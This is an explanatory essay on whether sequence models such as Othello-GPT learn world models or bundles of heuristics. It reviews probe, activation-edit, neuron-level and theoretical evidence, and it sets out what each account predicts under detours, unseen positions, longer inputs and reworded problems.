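# What world-model and heuristic accounts of sequence models predict under distribution shift

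## Sequence models, hidden states and distribution shift

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in the beginning of a sequence and outputs a probability for each thing that could come next. The sequence may be a sentence, the moves of a board game, a set of driving directions or a sum written out digit by digit. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are sequence models for text. Many such sequences depend on a situation they never spell out, such as the board after the moves or the street corner after the turns. Researchers disagree about how networks manage to continue these sequences well. One account is that the network works out the situation and bases its output on it, and so contains a world model. The other is that it combines many narrow rules that happened to work on its training data, which the literature calls a "bag of heuristics". Good performance on familiar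 inputs fits both accounts, but they should predict different behavior on unfamiliar inputs, so much of the evidence comes from tests on material unlike the training data.

### Next-token training and the transformer

Training starts from a fixed list of tokens, which for text are words and pieces of words. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. It has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network receives the first tokens of a sequence and assigns a probability to every token in the list. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the average penalty over millions of sequences by making many small changes to the network's internal numbers. Othello-GPT started from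 random numbers and received only the moves, with no information about the board, such as which squares are adjacent, or about the two players taking turns.

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in Othello-GPT), and passes the vector up through a stack of layers (eight in Othello-GPT). Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier positions in the sequence to the present one, and the other part, a small network known as an MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place:

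x′ = x + Attention(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At each layer, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

A transformer has the same number of layers whether its input holds three tokens or three thousand. A result that layer 5 computes at one token is available to the next token only from layer 6 upward. This makes it difficult for a transformer to follow a changing situation. The obvious method is to compute each new state from the old state and the new input, which *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) writes as sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). A transformer that worked this way would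 need at least one further layer for every token. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) points out that an eight-layer network therefore cannot be updating an Othello board move by move, since a game can run to 60 moves. It has to use some shortcut that computes the present state from the whole history at once.

The shortcut is easy on a perfectly regular street grid, where a walker's position depends only on the number of steps taken in each direction, which a network can add up in any order. Othello is harder because the order of the moves matters. For the hardest problems of this type, such as following five cups through a long series of swaps, *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that no transformer of fixed depth can succeed at every length. This result assumes a standard conjecture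 of complexity theory, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which roughly states that some problems need circuits whose depth grows with the input. For sequences of limited length, Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer can solve a broad class of these problems with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the length. The proofs don't establish that training will find such a solution.

A language model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results as tokens, which then become input to its first layer. Newer designs also include recurrent layers, which carry a state directly from one token to the next. Olmo Hybrid has three of these for every attention layer. Othello-GPT and the street-map models use neither method. If such a model fails on a very long input, the cause may be that it has too few layers, even if it represents the state correctly on shorter inputs.

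### The state behind a sequence

Black and White play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with two discs of each colour in the centre. The players take turns, and Black begins. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, with no gap. All discs trapped this way flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move.

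The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* includes a short sample game in which Black opens at C4 and White replies at C3. The table follows that game and adds a third move.

| Moves so far | Black discs | White discs | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | D5, E4 | D4, E5 | Black: C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| C4 | C4, D4, D5, E4 | E5 | White: C3, C5, E3 |
| C4 C3 | C4, D5, E4 | C3, D4, E5 | Black: C2, D3, E6, F5 |
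| C4 C3 D3 | C4, D3, D4, D5, E4 | C3, E5 | White: C5, E3 |

Othello-GPT receives only the first column. The disc on D4 changes colour at each of the three moves, but no token names D4, because the four centre squares are full from the start and have no tokens. To produce the last column, a model must in effect recover the middle two or find a substitute that gives the same answer.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what may follow. In Othello, it is the board and the player to move. How the board was reached does not matter. For example, the moves D3 C3 C4 lead to the position in the last row, so the same replies are legal after either sequence. State tracking is working out the current state from the sequence so far, and rule application is working out what that state allows. A failure in either can lead a model to output the same illegal move.

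Computer science has a standard description of such systems, the deterministic finite automaton. It is an imaginary machine with a finite number of states. It begins in one of them and takes in tokens one at a time, and the present state and the new token together fix the next state. In symbols, an automaton is W = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F):

- Q is the finite set of states, and q₀ is the state at the start.
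- Σ is the finite set of tokens.
- δ: Q × Σ → Q is the transition function, which gives the next state for each pair of state and token.
- F is the set of accepting states, those in which the sequence so far counts as valid.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, simplify this by adding a single reject state with no way out and accepting all the others. In Othello, δ(q₀, C4) is then the position in the second row of the table, while δ(q₀, A1) is the reject state, because a disc on A1 would trap nothing. The same scheme covers driving directions, where a state consists of the current intersection plus the destination. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections, which gives 4,580² pairs, or about 21 million states including one for a finished trip. State tracking, as Merrill and colleagues use the term, amounts to simulating an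 automaton of this kind. Finite automata suit games and maps well but open-ended text much less well, and Vafa and colleagues name their reliance on them as the main limitation of their approach.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

The training distribution is how likely each sequence is to appear in the training data. Distribution shift occurs when the test inputs follow a different distribution. Inputs can be new to the model without any shift. Li and colleagues tested Othello-GPT on millions of games that were not in its training data, but they generated those games in the same way as the training games, by random legal play, so the distribution was the same.

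Whether an input is unusual depends on the training set. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on random games and another on championship games, so a random game is ordinary for the first version but unusual for the second. Similarly, a route that circles a block is normal for a street-map model trained on random walks but very unusual for one trained on shortest paths.

An unusual history is a legal sequence of tokens that rarely or never appeared in training, even if the state it leads to is common. Suppose every training game opened with C4. The sequence D3 C3 C4 would then be an unusual history, although it ends in the same familiar position as C4 C3 D3. A model that bases its output on the state alone should give the same output for both sequences, if it tracks the state correctly through the unfamiliar one.

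An unusual state is a situation that is itself new, such as a position that careful players avoid or a trip between two places that no training trip connected. The extreme case is an Othello board that no sequence of legal moves can produce, so testing it on Othello-GPT requires changing the network's internal activations directly.

Some test inputs are longer than any training sequence, as when a model that learned to add five-digit numbers receives ten-digit ones. Handling such inputs correctly is called length generalisation. The rules may be the same at every length, but the model must account for more steps with the same number of layers.

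Changing a problem's wording or rules changes how its tokens relate to the world. New names in a word problem change only the tokens that describe the underlying states and transitions. A new rule, such as a chess knight that moves differently, keeps the tokens but replaces the transition function δ. A model should therefore give the equivalent answer when the names change, but a different answer when the rule changes.

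Real tests often combine these shifts. In a detour, the researcher replaces the model's proposed turn with another legal one. This creates an unusual history, may lead to an unusual pair of intersection and destination, and usually makes the trip longer. A wrong turn after a detour is therefore not enough to show which of these changes caused the error.

### Probes and activation edits

Researchers can also look at activations, the numbers a network computes on a particular input. A probe is a small classifier, trained separately, that predicts some quantity from these activations. For Othello-GPT, the probe takes the 512 activations at one layer and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. Its accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because even an untrained network's activations carry some information about the input. When Li and colleagues probed a network with random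 weights, linear probes got between 26% and 29% of squares wrong, whereas always answering "empty" gets about half wrong. Accuracy also depends on the labels. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes reached only about 75% accuracy on black, white and empty, but above 99% once they relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move. A probe may therefore fail because its labels were badly chosen. Even when a probe succeeds, it shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

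An activation edit tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. The researcher runs the network on a game, changes the activations partway through so that the probe decodes a different board, and lets the computation continue. If the edit turns one disc from white to black and the network then predicts the moves that would be legal on the altered board, the activations that the probe picked out affect the network's predictions. Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps, each of which brought the probe's output closer to the target board. They repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen layer upward, because editing only one was unlikely to work when later layers also use information that the edit has not changed. Nanda and colleagues simply added a vector that stands for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

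### Surface statistics or the process behind them

Li and colleagues asked whether networks merely memorise "surface statistics", meaning a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process generating the sequences, or rely on an internal representation of that process. A network can't plausibly rely on memorising whole games, because Othello has far too many possible games. The open question is what the network has learned that carries over to new games, and a large set of local rules could carry over quite far.

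Good scores on familiar inputs cannot show whether a sequence model has learned a world model or a set of heuristics. The training loss is an average over the training distribution, so sequences that never occur there contribute nothing to it, and two networks can agree on common sequences but differ on rare ones. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Position* that models with equivalent test loss can behave very differently.

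Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is legal if the column has room. A "model" that ignores the game gives each column a probability of 1/7. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and only one of those 1,001 heights is full, so all seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states. In all of those states the model predicts only legal moves, though it keeps no record of the board. Until a column fills up, its predictions are the same as those of a model that counts the discs.

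Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model whose next-token predictions are exactly right after every valid sequence must reproduce the automaton's whole set of valid sequences. That would settle the matter as far as outputs go, but no finite test covers every sequence, and even perfect outputs would leave open how the network computes them. Researchers have therefore turned to tests away from the training distribution, mainly in these settings:

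- Street maps: a transformer learns from taxi trips through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and then has to cope with detours.
- Othello: researchers give Othello-GPT and its relatives unusual games, or edit the board that a probe finds in their activations.
- Chess: models trained on game records face unfamiliar positions, in a game whose state includes facts that the board does not show, such as whether a king has already moved.
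- Arithmetic: models add or multiply numbers with more digits than those in training, where the state includes what has been carried from one column to the next.
- Word problems: language models receive mathematical or logical problems with new names, new wording or changed rules, often without an agreed list of states against which to check them.

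## The world-model account and its predictions

Li and colleagues use "world model" to mean an understandable model of the process that produces the training sequences. In Othello-GPT, that means tracking the board and applying the rules to it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why next-token training might produce a world model without anyone designing it. If telling two situations apart helps to predict the next token, a network that does so has a lower loss. The board also summarizes the move history well, so a network that computes it doesn't need a separate rule for each of the many move sequences that lead to the same position.

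### A formal definition

Let h be a history and ha the same history followed by the token a. A sequence model m contains a world model if there are three functions:

- φ maps each history h to an internal state φ(h).
- u is the update rule, which gives the next internal state: φ(ha) = u(φ(h), a).
- r is the readout, which turns the internal state into next-token probabilities: m(h) = r(φ(h)).

The internal states must also match the real ones, meaning that φ(h) = φ(h′) exactly when q(h) = q(h′), where q(h) is the real state after h. Otherwise any network would satisfy the definition, because φ could store the whole history, u could append each new token, and r could be the entire network. Under this condition, the output can depend on the history only through the real state, so C4 C3 D3 and D3 C3 C4, which lead to the same state, must produce the same output.

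This requirement may be too strict for models trained on human games, because the best guess about the next move may depend on how strong the players are, and earlier moves carry information about that. Vafa and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only which continuations a model treats as possible, not the probability it assigns to each.

The update rule describes which boards the model computes, not how it computes them. An eight-layer transformer cannot apply u sixty times in a row. But if it computes the right board after every history by some other method, its boards still satisfy the equation, because the real boards do.

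Published definitions include different parts of this definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require a simple function, such as a linear one, that maps a network's activations to a simplified picture of the world. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner receives camera images, and its position on a floor plan can be read from its activations. They leave the effects of actions to future work, so their definition has no u. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, so a representation of the current state alone is not enough. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) uses a map from inputs to states and requires the output to be a function of the state. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025)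 defines learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables that generated the data.

Some disputes about whether a network "has a world model" are therefore partly about definitions. A program that looks up the answer for every possible sequence of tic-tac-toe moves would pass the behavioral test of Vafa and colleagues. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count it as having a world model, because they are asking how the system works.

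### Three strengths of the claim

The weak claim is that a probe can decode the state from the network's activations. Successful decoding is informative only if the state was not already easy to read from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input would recover it. In Othello, a square is occupied if its token has appeared, so decoding which squares are empty shows very little. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step. The colour of a disc is a much better test, because it depends on every time the disc has flipped.

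The middle claim is that the network uses the state to produce its output, which is what activation edits test.

The strong claim is that one compact procedure computes and updates the state. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) measures compactness by description length. A hypothesis H compresses data D if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), where L is the length of the shortest description. The rules of Othello fit on a page however many games they cover, while a memorised list of games grows with each new one.

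The middle claim could be true even if the strong claim is false. A network might compute an accurate board with hundreds of unrelated rules, each covering a few squares and a few patterns of moves, and then use that board to compute its output. Beckmann and Queloz argue that networks can learn compact procedures, citing "grokking", in which a network memorises its training data and much later starts to generalise, typically as its internal complexity falls. But they also argue that the same network contains cruder heuristics alongside these procedures, so the strong claim may be true of some tasks and not others.

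### The evidence from Othello

Othello gives the account its strongest case. The table shows the share of squares that each method got wrong, at whichever layer worked best.

| Method | Labels | Network | Squares wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common contents of each square at that move | black, white, empty | none | 38.2% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | untrained | 25.4% | Li and colleagues |
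| Linear probe | black, white, empty | trained on random games | 20.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | trained on championship games | 9.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | trained on random games | 1.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | trained on random games | 0.4% | Nanda and colleagues |

A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it might be computing part of the board itself. It did poorly on the untrained network, so this probably explains little of its accuracy. The linear result is better evidence, since a linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations. The linear probe's accuracy also rose from 90.9% at the lowest layer probed to 99.6% at the second highest, which suggests that the network builds up the board over several layers. I would expect this pattern if the network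 were computing the board, but it does not show that the computation is compact.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, halfway through the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common as the game went on. They suggest that simpler methods may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the network's internal board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network seems to use the board together with something else.

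Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After each model was trained on nearly 24 million random games, its top predicted move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. The result does not depend on one architecture.

Their evidence about internal states is weaker. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and after alignment the average similarity was between 69% and 97%, depending on the pair of models and the dataset. But they ran the comparison on versions trained on only 20,000 games, which still chose illegal moves about 15% to 38% of the time. The method also compares models with each other rather than with the board, so two models could score well because they share the same mistakes.

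Yuan and Søgaard also had the fully trained models generate two moves in a row, and the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is surprising because a model that was as reliable after its own move as after a move from the data should fail on no more than about 0.2% of pairs. Yuan and Søgaard link the difficulty to longer-term strategy, but making a legal move requires only the current board and the rules.

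### The theoretical argument

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that sufficiently robust behavior requires a causal model, whatever the network looks like inside. They describe the environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. An agent observes some of them, makes a decision and receives a utility. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. A shift is an intervention that replaces the value v of a variable with f(v), regardless of the other variables, or a random mixture of such interventions. The theorem has four main premises:

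- The agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, on any of the environment's variables.
- The agent receives a description of the shift that has occurred.
- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility.
- The best decision depends on the environment's distribution, so the agent cannot simply do the same thing everywhere.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, the causal structure and probabilities of every variable that influences the utility can be recovered from the agent's decisions. The only exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. The recovered model is exact when regret is zero, but when regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to δ and weak causal links may be missing.

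The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose the agent has no observations and must choose between two options. The first option's advantage over the second is Δ_A under intervention A, which is positive, and Δ_B under intervention B, which is negative. If A occurs with probability p and B otherwise, the first option's overall advantage is pΔ_A + (1 − p)Δ_B. An optimal agent switches where this equals zero, so the value of p at that point gives the ratio of Δ_A to Δ_B. Enough of these ratios determine the whole model.

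A model that fails badly on some of these shifts does not meet the theorem's first premise, so the theorem implies nothing about it. It may have learned no causal model, a partial one, or a good one that it uses badly. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to require some causal knowledge, but they do not prove this. Since the networks in this debate fail on some shifts, the theorem does not show what they have learned.

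The theorem also does not establish the strong claim, or even that a simple probe would find the state. An agent has "learned" a causal model, in the theorem's sense, if someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. An enormous collection of narrow rules that gave good decisions under every shift would meet this definition.

Later work relaxes several of the premises. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. This setting is closer to that of a model generating a whole route, where each turn changes the situation for the next.

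Richens and colleagues consider agents that pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals in an environment they can fully observe. If the agent's success rate is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its choices determine each transition probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not encode the transition probabilities at all. Next-token predictors are only loosely comparable to such an agent, because predicting even one token can require the state built up over a long history.

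*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) probably has the most relevant result for sequence models. It covers agents that see only part of the environment, act partly at random and perform well only on average. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after two different histories, but the right answer to some yes-or-no question about the future is "yes" with probability at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. If this happens in a fraction κ of the tests, the agent's average regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is at least 2γκ/(1 + 2γ). With γ = ¼ and κ = 3%, this minimum is 1%.

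Good performance thus rules out merging histories that need different confident predictions, but only where the tests check the difference. In the game with seven columns of 1,000 rows, next-move tests don't distinguish a column with 10 discs from one with 500, so a model can achieve low regret on them without counting the discs.

### What the account predicts

The definition leads to a prediction for each kind of distribution shift, but each one needs an extra assumption.

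**Detours.** After a detour, the state is the intersection where the forced turn ends, together with the same destination. Since the output depends only on the state, the model should continue as it would on any other trip through that intersection to that destination. This assumes that the model still tracks the state correctly after turns that were rare in training, and that it has learned what to do from the new intersection. A model trained on shortest paths may have seen very few turns away from the destination.

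**Unseen positions.** A model should apply the same rules to an unfamiliar but well-formed position. This prediction depends on a readout r that works from the parts of the board, for instance by checking the lines of discs around each empty square. The definition alone does not guarantee this, because r could be a huge table with one entry for each familiar board. The prediction also depends on the internal state being able to represent the new arrangement.

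In column addition, the state includes the carry c. At each column with digits a and b, the model writes (a + b + c) mod 10 and carries ⌊(a + b + c)/10⌋. If it learned this procedure from adding five-digit numbers, it should be able to add longer numbers by repeating the procedure for each extra column. This assumes that the model can match up digits at positions it never saw in training, and that it has enough layers, or room to write intermediate results, for the extra steps.

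**Rewording.** The world-model account predicts that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same internal state and so to the same answer. There is some evidence that language models can represent different descriptions of a thing in the same way. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across different descriptions, languages and even images. The prediction assumes that the rewording leaves the problem unchanged and that the model reads the new wording correctly. Freeborn separates an internal model from the "bridge principles" that connect it to its target. A language model could therefore have a sound procedure for solving a problem and still answer wrongly because an unfamiliar phrase led it to the wrong starting state.

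## The heuristic account and its predictions

The heuristic account grew out of work on earlier neural networks that did well on their test data by exploiting regularities that did not hold elsewhere. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photos of skin lesions. It was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photo contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training photos. The heuristic account holds that sequence models learn so many rules of this type that the combined result can look like knowledge of a board or a map.

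### Bundles and coverage

A heuristic bundle is a set of rules whose contributions add up to a score for each possible next token. Rule i has a condition cᵢ(h), which equals 1 if a certain pattern appears in the history h and 0 if it doesn't. It also has a weight wᵢ(a) for each token a, which is negative if the pattern counts against that token. The score of a is then

s(a, h) = Σᵢ wᵢ(a) cᵢ(h),

and tokens with higher scores receive higher probabilities. This form suits a transformer, since every layer adds its output to the residual stream. In a network with many layers, later rules can also respond to patterns in the output of earlier ones.

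Each condition must be local, meaning it depends on a small part of the input, such as a few recent turns or a single line of squares. Without this restriction the definition would fit every network, because a bundle with one rule for every possible history could reproduce any network. The rules are also separate, so a rule for one line of discs along the top edge of an Othello board does not help with the same line along the left edge.

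A bundle covers a history if the rules that fire give every permitted token a higher score than every forbidden one. It fails where a necessary rule is missing or where misleading rules outweigh the correct ones. In the sample game C4 C3 D3, Black's move at D3 is legal only because it traps the white disc on D4 against the black disc on D5. A bundle without a rule for that line would score D3 too low. White can then play E3, which traps D3 against C3 and E4 against E5. Either capture makes the move legal, so a bundle with a rule for only one of them may still score E3 high enough.

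Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define coverage from the training data, so they can calculate it before testing a model. Two fragments of input count as equivalent if swapping one for the other leaves the answer unchanged in at least k training contexts and changes it in none. The training data covers every input that a chain of swaps between equivalent fragments can produce from a training example.

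In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-layer GPT-2 model on 10,000 examples of an artificial task with 50 possible tokens. The first two tokens determine a hidden value, and that value and a third token determine the answer. Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, no matter how long the model trained. On covered inputs, accuracy was higher and improved sooner when k was larger. A model can therefore fail on a rare combination even if the training data contains, in principle, enough information to solve it.

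The chance-level result is less informative than it looks, because Chang and colleagues filled in the task's underlying tables at random and no learner could have worked out the missing entries. Where the network succeeded, it grouped its activations by the hidden value, which is a simple kind of state, so pattern matching in this sense can produce a representation of the state.

Success on new combinations can be misleading too. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested models that had to apply a chain of functions to a string without writing out the steps. Accuracy on new chains was between 70% and 100% in some settings and near zero in others. Some of the successes were on new chains that produce the same output as a familiar chain for many strings.

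### The rules inside Othello-GPT

The most detailed evidence for the heuristic account comes from Othello-GPT, which is also the strongest case for the world-model account. Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and Rager (2024) started from the finding that Othello-GPT computes the board state and uses it to predict moves, and tried to work out how it does each.

For the board, they found a rule in the first two layers that applies when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who made the move. This is often correct, because a disc on A4 can trap the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule also applies when the move has not flipped those discs, and the network then needs several more layers to reach the correct board. In many games, the estimate for a square rose and fell from layer to layer, as it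 should if the network adds up many rules that are each usually but not always right.

They looked for neurons that detect the patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern is a line from the empty square to the disc that completes the trap. They scored each neuron with F1, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of cases it detects, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons detected a pattern, or a small set of patterns for the same move, with an F1 above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6, counting the first layer as 0, covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised this share to 90.6%.

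These figures probably understate the coverage. The board has 1,036 straight lines of three to eight squares, counting each line once from each end, but 76 of them start on one of the four centre squares, where no move is possible. Without those 76, the shares would be about 81% and 98%.

Lin and colleagues then switched off the pattern neurons. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. An effect this small makes sense if several neurons support each move. In the last layer, switching off pattern neurons raised the probability of the move by 15% on average, so those neurons normally lower it. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because training on random games rewards a network for giving all legal moves the same probability.

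Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played. The move count helps predict legal moves because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in the game, but this is a pattern in typical games rather than a rule of Othello. Lin and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT is probably just a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a single succinct algorithm.

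The follow-up *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, including Karvonen and Rager, 2025) describes each neuron by a decision tree, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The rest may take part in computations that no short rule describes.

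Singh and colleagues also tested whether the rules work as the trees suggest. For each square, they switched off the neurons matched to one pattern that makes a move there legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern. When a different pattern made the same move legal, it fell that far in 0.76% of positions. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons are specific to their patterns. But in most positions with the matched pattern, the probability did not fall that far, so the network must have other ways of supporting the move.

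There is also mild evidence against a pure bundle of heuristics. Singh and colleagues cite Maar (2025), who identified "flip" circuits that are not rule-based and that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board. Flips are the hardest part of tracking an Othello board, so a general mechanism for them would be an important exception. But it would not show that the whole board comes from one compact procedure.

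### Rules and shortcuts in shallow networks

The transformer's design gives a reason to expect rules like these. A single component for calculating flips would need its own earlier results as input, and Othello-GPT cannot have one because it cannot feed its finished board back into its earlier layers. The network must instead use partly computed information about earlier boards, and rules that are probably right are one way to do that.

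A general routine for checking lines might not be much more compact either. The network would have to apply it to every square in a single pass, which could take up as much of the network as a separate rule for each line. A bundle of rules may therefore be close to the best that a network of this shape can do, although nobody has shown that a more compact solution is impossible.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with far fewer layers than the sequence has tokens. Each token acts as a function that turns the automaton's current state into its next one. A network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so 64 tokens take six rounds of combining instead of 64 steps. Some automata need even fewer layers. One layer is enough to tell whether a sequence contains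 an odd number of 1s, because attention can count the 1s and the MLP can convert the count into "odd" or "even".

They also trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. These networks learned from the correct states, which is usually easier than inferring them from next tokens alone.

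The learned shortcuts did much worse under distribution shift. In the odd-or-even task, half of the training tokens were 1s, and accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test sequences moved away from half. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues think the network learned the answer separately for each count it had often seen, so it had no answer for unusual counts. A recurrent network made no errors on either test, and neither did transformers that had a bias towards recent tokens and were trained to write out intermediate states.

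A shortcut differs from a bundle because it can be both compact and exact. But the part that turns counts into answers behaves like a bundle if it has learned a separate rule for each familiar count. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) later extends the theory to automata that output numbers, but leaves open whether models trained on practical tasks use such shortcuts.

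### Whether a board built from rules is a world model

A board computed by many separate rules can still satisfy the middle claim, as seems to be the case in Othello-GPT. Rules in the earlier layers help build the board, and the pattern neurons in later layers respond to it. When Singh and colleagues removed the directions their probe relied on, a newly trained linear probe did no better than chance, so the network seems to have one linear representation of the board, not several copies scattered across unrelated rules. The rules found so far count against only the strong claim that a single compact procedure computes the board.

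In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, but argues that a world model should also be abstract and efficient. She compares the network to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles ancient astronomers used to fit the motions of the planets. A better model would be like an orrery, a mechanical solar system whose parts move as the planets do. She expects bundles of heuristics to be brittle in sufficiently new situations, such as Othello on a 10×10 board.

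I don't think this example separates the two accounts. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so even a network with a perfect model of the ordinary game would need retraining. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* provides better evidence for Mitchell's view. It found that networks whose moves were nearly always legal did not rely on the board when they learned new tasks.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further, arguing in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models don't form proper world models, which he defines as stable, updatable internal representations of a set of entities. His chess example is essentially an argument about coverage of the training data. Common sequences are enough for the opening, but positions become rarer as the game goes on, and illegal moves appear. He calls Othello the only solid result on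 the other side. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he traces his view to his 1998 work, where he argued that neural networks generalise within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it.

His examples come from 2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3, and newer models may not make the same mistakes. A model can also fail for reasons other than lacking a world model, which leaves a gap in the argument. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map of Manhattan inside a network. The network used the map but still made illegal turns under distribution shift.

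### What a bundle should get wrong

A bundle of heuristics can produce an output that depends on how a state was reached, because different histories contain different patterns. A street-map model may therefore do worse after a detour than on an ordinary trip through the same intersection to the same destination. This prediction assumes that the rules respond to the turns themselves, not to an intermediate estimate of the location, and that the forced turns create patterns that were rare in training. Detours should therefore harm a bundle trained on random walks less than one trained on shortest paths.

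In Othello, a bundle of rules should fail where a position contains a pattern too rare in training to have produced a reliable rule, perhaps a corner move that traps six discs in a row. New positions alone should not cause failure, because a network that represented the board correctly and had a rule for each of the 960 usable lines would find the legal moves on any board, including boards that no legal game can produce. The failures should also be local. A network might handle a line along the top edge but not the same line along the left edge, while a single routine for checking lines would treat them alike. Testing this would require training games that contain one of the lines much more often than the other, which random games do not.

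The heuristic account predicts that performance will collapse on inputs just beyond the trained length. A model that learned separate rules for each of five columns of digits has no rule for the sixth. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do sums with a bag of heuristics. But the prediction assumes that the rules are tied to particular positions. The transformers that Liu and colleagues trained also failed on longer sequences, so a collapse does not show that a model lacked a compact method on shorter ones.

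If a model's heuristics are tied to particular words, changing the names in a word problem should change its answer. When the wording stays familiar but the rules of the problem change, a model that relies on a bundle of heuristics should give the old answer, because the wording still triggers the same heuristics. The first prediction is limited because even simple mechanisms can ignore names. Beckmann and Queloz describe induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. These heads work equally well for "Harry Potter" and for random tokens.

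These predictions require a way to tell in advance which patterns a bundle of heuristics lacks. Otherwise, anyone can explain a success by assuming the right rule was present and a failure by assuming it was missing. Lin and colleagues proposed checking whether Othello-GPT's errors occur in rare cases that its rules handle badly.

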